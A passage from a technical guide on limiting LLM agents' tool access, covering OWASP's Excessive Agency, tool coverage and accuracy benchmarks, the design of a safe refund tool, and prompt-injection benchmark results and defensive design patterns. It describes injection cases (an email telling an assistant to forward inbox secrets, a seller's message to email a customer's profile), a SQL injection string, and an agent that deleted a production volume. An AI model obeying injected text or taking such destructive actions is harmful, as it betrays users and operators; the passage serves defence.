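Whether a backup helps also depends on how the data was lost. In the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a children's science education business asked for the same data recovery as PocketOS after a SQL statement removed a whole group of tables and everything that depended on them. The respondent called the two cases very different. At PocketOS the agent had deleted the volume itself, and Railway keeps snapshots for that kind of event. A developer who relies on a host's backups should ask whether they cover a destructive SQL statement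 as well as the loss of a volume.

### Three causes of excessive agency

OWASP, a community that publishes guidance on software security, treats failures like these as one category. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines the problem as a weakness that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output lead to damaging actions, whatever made the model go wrong. It names three root causes:

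- Excessive functionality means that a tool includes functions its job doesn't require. A developer may want an agent to read documents, for example, but choose an extension that can also modify and delete them. ("Extension" is OWASP's word for a tool or a package of tools.)
- Excessive permissions means that a tool's credential allows more than the job requires. For example, a tool meant to read a database may connect with an account that can also insert, update and delete rows.
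- Excessive autonomy means that a high-impact action goes ahead without independent approval, as when a tool deletes a user's documents without asking.

OWASP applies all three to an assistant that summarises a user's email. The developer's chosen extension can also send messages, and an attacker sends an email instructing the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. An extension that only reads mail would remove the excess functionality, a read-only login to the mail service would remove the excess permission, and requiring the user to press "send" would remove the excess autonomy. OWASP adds that limiting the sending rate would reduce the damage but not prevent it. In the formula above, such a limit reduces n, the number of calls before a stop. It gives little protection if the first message contains the most sensitive information.

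OWASP advises developers to avoid, "where possible", open-ended extensions such as those that run a shell command or fetch any web address. Its example is an application that has to write output to a file. A tool that runs shell commands can do this, but it can also run any other command, so OWASP recommends a tool that only writes files. The developer still has to decide where it may write, because a tool that accepts any location could overwrite a program that the machine later runs.

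In August 2026 OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's summary, reports that Excessive Agency rose from sixth place to third, while its causes stayed the same and its recommended remedies changed little. For the first time, the ranking also used recorded incidents. OWASP collected 7,714 and could classify 6,639. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that practitioners' votes counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

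The higher rank is some evidence that agents with too much access cause real harm, but a count of incidents doesn't measure how much damage each one did. The count also depends on how well people defend themselves. The incident data alone would have dropped prompt injection from the list, but the vote kept it in first place. OWASP attributes this gap to organisations' efforts to prevent prompt injection. A developer therefore can't use the ranking to estimate the likely loss from a tool.

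All three causes contributed to the PocketOS deletion. The agent could run any command, the token gave access to the whole account, and Railway's API required no confirmation. A confirmation prompt inside Cursor might have stopped the request, but only if it covered commands the agent wrote itself. OWASP recommends that the system receiving a request decide whether to allow it, instead of leaving that decision to the model. At Railway, that would have meant a check in the API, which every route to the volume had to pass through.

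Some practitioners object to the emphasis on restriction. In an article by the security company ReversingLabs, Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, argues that an agent with less agency is less able to find and fix its own security gaps. He adds that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent generates new behaviour on each run. He prefers systems that detect failures quickly, find the cause and adapt. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which makes login software, replies in effect that permissions can be predictable even when the model isn't. If a fooled agent can reach only one record, he says, what would have been a breach becomes a minor incident recorded in a log.

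Maccherone's point about repair applies mainly to agents that maintain software. A support agent can report a fault without having permission to refund every order. Faster detection would still limit the loss from the shop's capped refund tool, but not from a call like `volumeDelete`, which did all its damage at once.

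## Estimating what narrow tools rule out

The bound refund tool limits the shop's exposure to about $200 per session, but an agent can't use it to tell a customer which of her orders came late. A team can estimate how much a set of tools rules out before choosing it, just as it can estimate damage. The measure is coverage, the share of real requests an agent can complete with a given set of tools.

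Narrow tools limit an agent in three ways. Some requests match no tool. Others need a long chain of calls, which uses more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) and adds errors. Adding tools to fill these gaps gives the model more tools to confuse with each other. Elastic's *The shell tool is not a silver bullet for context engineering* describes versatile tools as having a high ceiling, because they don't limit what an agent can attempt, and specialised tools as having a low floor, because an agent can use them with little reasoning.

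### Requests that no tool can express

An agent can't refund half an order with `issue_refund`, no matter how many times it calls the tool or how capable its model is. *Agentic NL2SQL to Reduce Computational Costs* (2025) describes the same kind of limit for agents that read data through API endpoints, the fixed addresses where a service answers particular requests. These agents can't get data that the endpoints don't return, whereas an agent that writes SQL can.

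The database role limits broad tools too. Under a read-only role, even a correctly written SQL statement for a partial refund fails. A team that lists missing operations should therefore note whether the tool or the permission blocks each one, since widening the tool won't fix a missing permission. It should also note which gaps are deliberate, because an agent's inability to issue partial refunds isn't a loss if the shop's policy forbids them.

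### Requests that take many calls

Suppose a manager asks the agent, "Which product has the most late orders?" If each row of `orders` holds one product's ID, a single statement answers the question:

```sql
SELECT product_id, count(*) AS late_orders
FROM orders
WHERE delivered_on > promised_on
GROUP BY product_id
ORDER BY late_orders DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

With SQL, the database can read all the orders and return one row to the model. If the agent has only `get_order(order_id)`, it has to read every order, because any order it skips could change the answer. At one second per call, 400,000 calls take more than four and a half days. At 100 tokens per order, the results come to 40 million tokens. A tool that lists 100 orders at a time reduces the calls to 4,000 but leaves the tokens unchanged. A filter for late orders helps more, but if 5% of orders are late, the agent still has to read 20,000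 orders.

The model then has to count what it has read, and models do this unreliably. *Oolong* (2025) tested models on questions that require combining information from many parts of a long text. On its synthetic tasks, GPT-5's score fell from 85.6 with 8,000 tokens of input to 46.4 with 128,000, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 90.9 to 62.4. Newer models may do better, but the shop's orders would fill a 128,000-token input more than 300 times.

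*User as Code* (2026) tested counts and similar calculations over personal records such as trips and meals. Gemini 3 Flash made no mistakes with up to 100 records in its input, but its accuracy fell to 90% with 200 or more. A memory system that retrieved only the 20 most relevant items got 15% right at 200 records. When Gemini could also run Python on the full data, it answered every question correctly, even with 500 records. The shop can leave the counting to software by using SQL, a typed tool such as `late_orders_by_product()`, or code that calls typed tools in a loop. The loop would still have to fetch every order.

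Many lookup tools also cap the number of records they return, and the agent may not know that a list is incomplete. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) surveyed 418 lookup tools. Of the capped tools from MCP servers and toolkits, 85 (40%) didn't indicate that more records existed. In 73 of those 85 cases, the underlying service had reported that there were more, but the tool's code dropped the information. An agent that receives 100 late orders from such a tool can't tell whether the shop has 100 or 20,000. Returning the total with each list would fix this without widening the tool's authority.

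The first version of a calendar server built by Block, the payments company, had four tools that mirrored Google Calendar's interface, which listed calendars, listed events, looked up a time zone and found free slots. Block reports that a model could not use them to answer the question "How many meetings did I have last month?" This may be too strong, since the event tool accepted a start and an end time, so a model could in principle have listed the month's events and counted them. The second version copies events into tables in DuckDB, a small database program, and offers one tool that runs SQL on them. Block also added functions for common jobs, such as finding an hour when three people are free, so the model doesn't have to write the hardest queries from scratch.

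Even a short chain costs more than a single call. In a simple agent loop, the model reads the whole conversation again after each result. If the instructions, schemas and request take b tokens, and each call with its result adds r more, then n calls and a final answer require the model to read this many tokens:

```
tokens read = (n + 1) × b + r × n × (n + 1) / 2
```

With b at 3,000 and r at 500, one call takes 6,500 tokens and six calls take 31,500. Model providers charge less for text they have recently processed, so the bill rises more slowly than the token count. Errors also accumulate. If each call is right 98% of the time and the agent never corrects a mistake, all six calls succeed about 89% of the time. Agents do correct some mistakes, so this estimate is pessimistic.

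Block shortened such chains in its server for Linear, a program teams use to track their work. The first version had more than 30 tools, most of them thin wrappers around single queries. To find out which issues one employee was working on, an agent needed four to six calls, depending on how many teams the employee belonged to. Block then combined related tools. For example, `get_issue_info` took a parameter that determined whether it returned an issue's comments, labels or subscribers. The agent then had fewer tools to choose from, but it still needed a separate call for each piece of information.

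The latest version has two tools, `execute_readonly_query` and `execute_mutation_query`. Each accepts a statement in GraphQL, a language in which the caller lists the records and fields it wants from a web service. The same question now takes one call. Block keeps reading and writing in separate tools, following its advice that each tool should have a single level of risk so that users can more easily decide what to allow.

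Block gives no success rates for any version, so it's unclear whether answers became more correct as the number of calls fell. A typed tool such as `issues_assigned_to(email)` would also have answered this question in one call, and the same playbook advises developers to combine several internal calls into one tool for a user's whole task. The early servers were awkward because their tools followed the API's endpoints instead of the questions that employees asked. GraphQL's advantage over such typed tools is with questions that Block's developers didn't foresee.

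### Wrong choices among many tools

A team could instead write a typed tool for every gap it finds, but each tool's schema takes up space in the model's input even when the model doesn't use the tool. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites an example from Anthropic in which the definitions of 58 tools took about 55,000 tokens, or nearly 950 per tool.

More tools also lead to more wrong choices. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) gave a model every tool in a pool drawn from ToolBench, a public collection, and asked it to pick the right one. The model chose correctly 92.4% of the time with 15 tools and 78.2% with 640. With tools from Alibaba Cloud, 752 or more definitions did not fit in the model's input. In *JTPRO* (2026), doubling a collection from 500 to 1,000 tools mainly reduced how often models chose the right tool. When they did choose it, they still usually filled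 in its parameters correctly.

The number of tools may matter less than how similar they are. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) concludes that models get worse at choosing from a library as it grows mainly because they confuse similar options. The paper is about skills, which are packaged instructions for a kind of task, but the same probably holds for tools. A model is more likely to mix up `refund_order`, `refund_item` and `refund_shipping` than `refund_order` and `change_address`.

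A search step can reduce the number of tools the model sees. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) put more than 18,000 tools behind two, one that searches for a suitable tool and one that runs it. But search can miss the right tool. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), a shortlist of five drawn from 3,251 tools contained the right one only 64.7% of the time. List length mattered even for lists this short. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly 87.1% of the time when it always saw five tools, and 93.1% when the system varied the number and usually showed fewer.

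Merging tools can also go too far. In *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark*, Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues (2026) offered the same functions as eight to ten small tools, as four task-level tools, as a reading tool and a writing tool, or as a single tool with an "action" parameter. They ran 81 scenarios, such as securing a smart home for the night, on nine models small enough to run locally. With the four task-level tools, the models completed 16.4% more tasks than with the small tools and 33.6% more than with the single tool. With the single tool, they answered without calling any tool in 28.2% of runs. Larger models would probably cope better with both extremes. The single tool also offered a fixed menu of actions rather than a query language, so the experiment compares ways to divide a set of functions and doesn't test how much a tool should be able to express.

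### Coverage on the shop's log

The shop can estimate coverage from its own records. Suppose staff collect 1,000 customer requests, excluding those a person should handle anyway, such as legal threats. For each request, they write down a sequence of calls to the proposed tools that would complete it. If no such sequence exists, or if it is too long to be practical, they count the request as uncovered.

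In this invented log, three tools for looking up an order, refunding it and changing its delivery address cover 70% of requests. Five more, for jobs such as cancelling an order before it ships or resending an invoice, bring coverage to 85%. The last 150 requests are nearly all different, with ten kinds appearing twice and 130 appearing once.

| Tools | Requests covered, out of 1,000 | Requests gained per added tool |
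|---|---|---|
| 3 | 700 | 233 |
| 8 | 850 | 30 |
| 18 | 870 | 2 |
| 98 | 950 | 1 |

To get from 85% to 95%, the shop would have to write 90 more tools. At 950 tokens each, the definitions of all 98 would take about 93,000 tokens, and the model would have many more chances to choose the wrong tool.

The gain would also be smaller than it appears in the table, because eighty of the new tools each serve a request that occurred once in 1,000 and may not occur again for months. A team that measures coverage on the same log it used to build the tools will overestimate coverage, so it should measure on a fresh sample. An estimate of 85% is accurate to within about two percentage points with a sample of 1,000 requests, and to within about seven with a sample of 100.

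The source of the requests can bias the result. Customers who have learned that the agent can't do something may stop asking it, so emails and phone calls to human staff show what people want better than the agent's logs do. The question about late orders by product wouldn't appear in a customer log, because only managers ask it.

*From SQL Generation to Tool Selection* (Bogliolo, 2026) expects a curated set of tools to cover the large majority of a company's data requests and calls this a "95/5 heuristic". The figure is an assumption, not a measurement. For a request outside the set, Bogliolo would have an engineer write and review a new tool. That works well for recurring requests, but for a one-off request it takes more work than answering the customer by hand.

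The shop can convert coverage into staff time. If each of its 500 daily sessions contains one request and the tools don't cover 15% of them, staff must handle 75 requests a day. At six minutes each, that takes seven and a half hours. Going from eight tools to 18 would save staff ten requests a day, or one hour, if the new tools did as well as they did on the log. The shop can weigh that hour against the work of building and maintaining ten more tools.

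The shop should also check what the uncovered requests have in common. If 100 of the 150 are only requests for information, a query tool that can read only the customer's own rows might cover them all. The tool could run many kinds of queries but couldn't change anything, so the shop would gain ten percentage points of coverage without adding any risk of wrongful refunds.

### Coverage and accuracy

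Coverage is the share of requests an agent could complete if it made no mistakes. To estimate the share it will complete, the shop has to multiply coverage by accuracy, the share of covered requests that the agent gets right. Suppose eight typed tools cover 85% of requests with 95% accuracy, and a SQL tool covers 98% with 80% accuracy. The agent would complete about 81% of requests with the typed tools and about 78% with the SQL tool. A model that writes better SQL could reverse that order.

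*Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi et al., 2025) compared several kinds of tool on questions about 11 real databases. One version had seven general tools, such as `filter_data` and `sort_data`, which the model had to chain. Another split these further and added a separate tool to fetch each column. A third had an endpoint built for each question, so one call was enough. The paper also tested models writing SQL directly.

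| Model | Seven general tools | A tool per column | SQL on the same questions | An endpoint per question | SQL on the endpoint questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 9% | 40% | 31% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 9% | 39% | 38% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | 45% | 42% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6% | 16% | 38% | 47% | 27% |

SQL did far better than chains of small tools, and the purpose-built endpoints did better than SQL. With the general tools, most failures happened because models couldn't produce the format needed to link the calls. The models were from 2024 and answered in one attempt, so current models would score higher throughout. When the models could see each result before making the next call, the best reached 15% with the general tools and 50% with the endpoints.

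The endpoints' lead also depends on complete coverage. Elder and colleagues had software generate roughly 1,250 endpoints for roughly 1,250 questions. No company could do this for questions it hasn't heard yet. Having so many endpoints also made the agent less successful. Each question came with an average of 125 endpoints, and when the researchers removed 90% of them at random, always keeping the right one, GPT-4o's success rate as an agent rose from 50% to 71%.

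Bogliolo compared typed tools with SQL more directly, using a sample database of a film-rental business. Five tools designed around customers' questions scored 0.939 on average, where 1 means passing every check. A single `execute_sql` tool scored 0.666. Four thin tools that mostly mirrored the tables scored only 0.605, because they left the reasoning to the model but kept it from writing a better query.

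Part of the typed tools' advantage came from business rules a developer had written into them. A rental is overdue when its due date has passed, but models that wrote their own SQL often checked only whether the film was still out. The shop could have a similar problem with "late". If orders that haven't arrived have no delivery date to compare with the promised one, the query about late products above would miss them all.

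The test is seriously limited because, as Bogliolo acknowledges, the five tools were developed against the same 17 tasks used to evaluate them, so coverage was again nearly complete by design. The four models had only three to eight billion parameters, and larger models might close much of the gap. The result supports typed tools for known, recurring questions but doesn't show how they would do on the shop's last 15%.

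Vercel, which hosts web applications, reported what looks like the opposite result in December 2025. *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* describes d0, an internal agent that answers employees' questions about company data. The team removed most of d0's tools and gave it bash, a command shell, which let it read files describing the data.

| | Old d0 | New d0 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries answered | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
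| Average time | 274.8 seconds | 77.4 seconds |
| Average tokens | About 102,000 | About 61,000 |
| Average steps | About 12 | About 7 |

The test had only five queries, and the success rates differ by one query. Vercel also describes the old version's worst run, which failed after 724 seconds and 100 steps. Five runs averaging 12 steps total only 60, so either this run wasn't part of the test or the average left it out.

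More importantly, the test doesn't compare typed tools with SQL, because the post's code lists an `ExecuteSQL` tool in both versions. The removed tools had helped the model write its query, for instance by searching the schema, finding joins or checking syntax. Vercel's page for a talk about d0 describes the old design as individual function calls for every metric, but none of the 17 tools in the post's code is of that kind. The experiment therefore suggests that a capable model, here Claude Opus 4.5, can do without helpers that plan its queries.

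The broader tools also gave d0 little new authority. The shell ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that held copies of the description files, and the agent queried the data warehouse through a read-only schema. Vercel says the change worked only because the files were already well organised. These files formed a semantic layer, a set of agreed definitions of metrics, dimensions and joins. The team warns that with poor documentation, the agent would only produce bad queries faster.

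A month later, Vercel and Braintrust, a company that sells software for testing AI applications, compared the bash shell with SQL (Goyal, 2026, *Testing if "bash is all you need"*). They gave agents questions about issues and proposed code changes from GitHub. One agent queried a database with SQL, another used bash on the same data stored as files, and a third had only simple tools for searching and reading those files.

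| Agent | Accuracy | Average tokens | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 100% | 155,531 | $0.51 | 45 seconds |
| Bash | 52.7% | 1,062,031 | $3.34 | 401 seconds |
| File tools | 63.0% | 1,275,871 | $3.89 | 126 seconds |

The two companies later found faults in the test that produced these first results. Some shell commands timed out because they had to check 68,000 files. Five of the expected answers were ambiguous or wrong, and in some cases bash had found valid results that the scoring rejected. An error in loading the data had also shifted some answers by one. Goyal's post and Vercel's copy of it both report that the gap narrowed significantly after the fixes, but neither gives the new accuracy figures in the text. The 47-point gap in the table is therefore not the final result.

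SQL still used far fewer tokens in that first run because the data consisted of records with known fields, which SQL is designed to filter and count. A shell can express almost any operation, but an agent using one has to build those filters and counts out of text-processing commands. A tool's breadth thus doesn't predict how well an agent will use it. The Android agents repaired more builds with specific tools, while the agents that Mak and colleagues tested in a simulated company did better with a shell.

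Goyal's team also gave one agent both bash and SQL. It ran a query and then searched the files to check the answer. This agent was consistently right, while the agent with only SQL occasionally made mistakes in repeated runs. The checking roughly doubled the number of tokens used. The shop could check its refunds in a similar way by adding a read-only tool, which wouldn't give the agent any more power to pay out money.

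## Building a narrow typed tool

Of all the shop's tools, the refund tool needs the most care because it pays out money that the shop may not get back. A developer in a hurry might start with this schema:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund an order.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "customer_id": { "type": "integer" },
      "order_id": { "type": "integer" },
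      "amount_cents": { "type": "integer" },
      "reason": { "type": "string" }
    }
  }
}
```

The code behind it looks up the order, adds a refund and returns the order to the model:

```python
async def issue_refund(db, customer_id, order_id,
                       amount_cents, reason):
    order = await db.fetchrow(
        f"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = {order_id} "
        f"AND customer_id = {customer_id}")
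    if order is None:
        return "Error"
    await db.execute(
        f"INSERT INTO refunds (order_id, amount, reason) "
        f"VALUES ({order_id}, {amount_cents}, '{reason}')")
    return dict(order)
```

The draft will refund any order to anyone, for any amount and as often as the model calls it. It looks narrow because it performs one business action and checks who owns the order.

### From the draft to a safe tool

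The developer should start by writing the business action as a sentence, such as "Give the logged-in customer back some or all of the price of one delivered order, once." Each part of that sentence becomes a check in the code. A tool built from an existing command tends to include capabilities nobody wanted. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) gives the example of `find`, a Unix command that searches for files but can also execute code on the files it finds. The paper recommends giving the agent a tool that only searches.

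Next, the developer fixes the SQL. The draft pastes the model's text into the statement, so a manipulated model could pass this as the reason:

```text
late'), (81443, 5000, 'late
```

The quotation mark ends the reason early, and the rest of the text adds a second row that refunds $50 on order 81443 (the shop stores money in whole cents). With a prepared statement, the database would store the whole text as the reason and add only one row.

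The reason can then be limited to a fixed list, so that code can check the reason the model gives. For "late", it can compare the delivery date with the promised date. The shop allows "late" and "damaged". The simplest version of its tool also accepted "missing", but the shop now leaves those cases to staff because a parcel that never arrived has no delivery date to check.

The draft's ownership check fails because the model supplies both numbers. A customer can claim to be customer 20618 and ask for a refund on that customer's order, and the two numbers will match. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the same risk in a furniture retailer's chatbot, where a user might get the agent to return someone else's order. They suggest either asking for the user's credentials when the agent attempts the action or blocking access to other users' data for the whole session. The shop does the latter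 by removing `customer_id` from the schema and taking it from the login. Laravel, which makes a web application framework, built its support agent this way. Application code passes the user's ID to each tool when it creates the tool, so a prompt injection can't change whose data the tool returns.

The remaining conditions also belong in code, since the model may overlook a rule in the tool's description. The order must have a delivery date, and the amount can't exceed the price. The developer should put the rule against a second refund in the database itself:

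```sql
ALTER TABLE refunds ADD UNIQUE (order_id);
```

If the code instead checked for an earlier refund and then added a new one, two simultaneous calls could both find none and both pay.

The shop also applies the caps from its damage estimate, $100 per refund and 20 calls per session, in case the ownership check has a bug. Failed calls count toward the 20, so the model can't try thousands of order numbers.

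The `UNIQUE` rule also makes repeated calls harmless. If the database records a refund but the connection drops before the model receives the result, the model will probably call the tool again. The second call adds no row, and the tool reports the existing refund, so the model can tell the customer the right amount. But the rule also means that a customer who has had one partial refund on an order must ask staff for another.

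The draft returns the whole order, including the delivery address and instructions. The model needs neither to confirm a refund, and the instructions may contain injected text, so the finished tool returns only the amount.

Finally, the model can do little with the message "Error". Tahler recommends a special error type that marks a failed call as one the model can correct and retry, for instance after it has used a column that doesn't exist. A refund tool also needs errors that end the attempt. If the tool reported only that the order arrived on time, the model might try again with the reason "damaged", which the code can't check. The error should therefore include an instruction to pass the customer to staff. The tool should return the same response whether an order belongs to someone else or doesn't exist, so that nobody can use it to find valid order numbers.

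The finished schema has three parameters:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund all or part of one delivered order of the customer in this chat. Each order can have one refund.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "integer" },
      "amount_cents": { "type": "integer",
                        "minimum": 1, "maximum": 10000 },
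      "reason": { "type": "string",
                  "enum": ["late", "damaged"] }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount_cents", "reason"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The application checks each call against this schema and then runs the code:

```python
FIND_ORDER = """
  SELECT total, promised_on, delivered_on
  FROM orders WHERE id = $1 AND customer_id = $2"""
ADD_REFUND = """
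  INSERT INTO refunds (order_id, amount, reason)
  VALUES ($1, $2, $3)
  ON CONFLICT (order_id) DO NOTHING"""
FIND_REFUND = "SELECT amount FROM refunds WHERE order_id = $1"

async def issue_refund(db, session, order_id,
                       amount_cents, reason):
    session.refund_calls += 1
    if session.refund_calls > 20:
        return "Limit reached. Pass the customer to staff."

    order = await db.fetchrow(
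        FIND_ORDER, order_id, session.customer_id)
    if order is None:
        return "No such order. Check the customer's order list."
    if order["delivered_on"] is None:
        return "Not delivered. Pass the customer to staff."
    if (reason == "late" and
            order["delivered_on"] <= order["promised_on"]):
        return "Not eligible. Pass the customer to staff."
    limit = min(order["total"], 10_000)
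    if not 0 < amount_cents <= limit:
        return f"The amount must be from 1 to {limit} cents."

    await db.execute(ADD_REFUND, order_id, amount_cents, reason)
    paid = await db.fetchval(FIND_REFUND, order_id)
    return f"The refund on this order is {paid} cents."
```

This version is several times as long as the draft, and the shop has to maintain it. But the customer who wanted half his money back can now get it from the agent.

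### Who fills in each parameter

Google builds the distinction between the model's values and the application's values into MCP Toolbox for Databases, its open-source Model Context Protocol server. A developer describes each tool in a configuration file, with a SQL statement and a list of parameters. The Toolbox documentation describes four kinds:

| Parameter | Who supplies the value | How it reaches the SQL |
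|---|---|---|
| Basic | The model | Through a placeholder |
| Authenticated | The server, from the user's login token | Through a placeholder |
| Bound | The application | Through a placeholder |
| Template | The model | As text inserted into the statement |

For the shop, a tool that lists a customer's late orders could combine the first two kinds:

```yaml
kind: tools
name: my_late_orders
type: postgres-sql
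source: shop-db
description: List this customer's recent late orders.
statement: |
  SELECT id, total, promised_on, delivered_on FROM orders
  WHERE customer_id = $1 AND delivered_on > promised_on
    AND promised_on > current_date - $2::int
  LIMIT 10
parameters:
  - name: customer_id
    type: integer
    description: Filled in from the login
    authServices:
      - name: shop-login
        field: customer_id
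  - name: days
    type: integer
    description: How many days to look back
    minValue: 1
    maxValue: 365
```

The model sets only `days`. When a customer logs in, the login service issues a token that identifies her, and the Toolbox server reads `customer_id` from it. The server ignores any `customer_id` in the request body.

An application sets a bound parameter in its own code when it loads the tool. Google's guide to using *MCP Toolbox for Databases* with its agent framework gives the example of binding a region and an API key, and notes that the model never sees the values. A bound parameter may protect less than an authenticated one if the agent has another route to the server. An agent with a shell might be able to send its own request with a different region, but it would need another user's token to change an authenticated ID.

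A placeholder can stand for a value but not for the name of a table or column, so developers use template parameters for those names. Google warns that template parameters are prone to SQL injection and advises developers to list the allowed values. It also provides ready-made tools such as `postgres-execute-sql`, but says they are typically safe only when a developer is in the loop.

An application can fix limits as well as identities. Databricks, a data platform company, documents a search tool in which the application fixes the number of results at three and the agent writes the query.

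### A typed tool that accepts any customer

Tahler's `update_user_payment_plan` limits the plan to a fixed list but leaves the user's ID to the model. It runs a prepared statement:

```sql
UPDATE users SET payment_plan = $1 WHERE id = $2 LIMIT 1
```

The `LIMIT 1` adds little protection, because an ID normally matches only one row already. MySQL accepts the clause in an `UPDATE`, but PostgreSQL does not. If the shop didn't cap calls to this tool, an agent that tried one ID per second could change all 100,000 customers' plans in about 28 hours.

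The remedy is close at hand. Each of Tahler's tools also receives an object called `ToolContext`, which carries secrets and information about the user without passing them through the model. The code can take the ID from there:

```python
async def update_my_payment_plan(context, payment_plan):
    await db.execute(
        "UPDATE users SET payment_plan = $1 WHERE id = $2",
        payment_plan, context.user_id)
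```

This works when customers change their own plans. If the agent helps staff change customers' plans, the customer's ID has to remain a parameter. The code should then bind the employee's identity and check that the employee is allowed to change that customer's plan. A cap on calls also matters more, since each employee can reach many customers.

### What narrow tools leave open

Suppose the shop adds `message_courier(order_id, text)`, which sends up to 200 characters to the delivery company. The tool can't change any order, but its text can hold twelve 16-digit card numbers. If the model has private data in its context and an attacker can read the courier's messages, the tool can leak that data. A parameter that accepts only "late" or "damaged" conveys a single bit per call.

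The agent's reply to the customer is another free-text channel. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a reply can include a link or image with private data in its address, and that displaying the image in the chat window sends the data. In their example, an attacker tricks a customer into pasting a malicious prompt into the chat. The ownership check can't prevent this leak, because the data belongs to the customer who is logged in. The shop can prevent the image attack by displaying replies as plain text.

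Tools that are harmless alone can also do harm together. Suppose an agent has `get_my_profile()`, which returns the logged-in customer's address and phone number, and `send_email(to, body)`. Neither tool can leak the profile alone, because `get_my_profile()` sends nothing outside the chat and `send_email` reads no data. But if the agent also reads messages from outside sellers, a seller could write one telling it to look up the profile and email it to him. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar case with the Unix commands `find` and `mv`, which locate and move files. An assistant limited to those two commands could still find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

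Reviewing tools one at a time won't reveal this problem. A developer can check the 28 pairs among the shop's eight tools by hand, but 98 tools would form 4,753 pairs. It is easier to note which tools read private data, which return text written by outsiders and which send something out, and then avoid giving one session all three kinds. The shop could also restrict `send_email` to the address in the customer's account.

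Some wrong calls pass every check. If a customer has two late orders and complains about one, the model may refund the other. Both orders belong to her, both arrived late, and neither has been refunded, so the code can't determine which one she meant. The application could show her the order and the amount and ask her to confirm them before issuing the refund.

### How often attackers take over agents with typed tools

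*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests prompt injection against agents with about 70 typed tools. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, set in a simulated office, chat workspace, travel agency and bank. Combining the tasks and goals within each setting gives 629 test cases. In each case, a tool returns data containing injected text. The most effective text was written as a message from the user, asking the agent to do something else first.

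GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in 47.7% of cases, and in 92% of cases in the chat workspace, where the attacker controlled much of the text the agent read. The narrow tools did not prevent these attacks because they could do what the attacker wanted, such as send money or share a link.

Debenedetti and colleagues then added a tool filter. Before the model reads any outside data, it lists the tools it needs for the user's task, and the software withholds the others. Attack success fell to 7.5%. The filter works well when the user's task only reads data and the attacker's goal requires writing data. It can't help when the task's own tools are enough for the attack, as they were in 17% of cases. For example, a user may want to book the cheapest top-rated hotel in London while an attacker injects instructions to book the most expensive one in Paris. Both bookings use the same tool.

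These results are now dated, and some newer models resist such attacks much better. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with attacks from the same benchmark. Attacks placed in a tool's results succeeded 37.5% of the time on average, but the set included older models such as GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 resisted all of them. With the identical text in the tool's description instead, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 18% to 41% of cases, depending on the setting. The shop writes its own descriptions, so this matters mainly if it installs tools from others.

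Other recent tests also find that an attack's success depends heavily on the model and the type of attack. *AgentSentry* (2026) reports that one family of attacks succeeded against Qwen3-Max 60.71% of the time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The competition also required attackers to conceal what they had done, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the others. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) finds that plain injected orders now almost always fail, but injected text that waits for a trigger still led several models to make harmful tool calls with valid arguments.

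The specificity of the user's request also affects how often attacks succeed. In *AutoDojo* (2026), attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash in the simulated bank succeeded 66.7% of the time when the request left the agent most freedom to choose its actions, and 13.9% when the request specified everything. An attack would therefore probably succeed less often when a customer writes "refund order 81442" than when they write "sort out my account".

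The tool filter has worked well against attacks, but its effect on task completion varies. On the bank's tasks with three models, Sakib and colleagues found that it reduced attack success to zero but also cut the share of completed tasks from 64.6% to 27.1%. *AgentSentry* reports that one model with a filter completed only 6.19% of tasks even without an attack. But in *VeriGrey* (2026), a filter on Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, stopped many attacks while the agent still produced a patch every time. The effect probably depends on how well a model can predict which tools it will need. The shop could avoid relying on that prediction by defining the sets of tools itself. A session that begins with "Where is my parcel?" would have only tools that read data until the customer asks for a refund.

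### Keeping injected text away from actions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and they look for designs that remain safe when this happens. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six patterns, each of which takes some ability away from the agent:

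| Pattern | What the developer changes | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results | React to a result, or serve a request that fits no action |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of calls before it reads outside data | Choose a different tool because of what it finds |
| Map-reduce | A separate, restricted model reads each document and gives, say, a yes or no | Handle tasks that don't divide into separate documents |
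| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never reads outside text, and another reads the text but has no tools | Let the content of the text guide the model with tools |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program before outside data arrives | Revise the program midway |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the customer's message before the model writes its answer | Fit the answer to details in that message |

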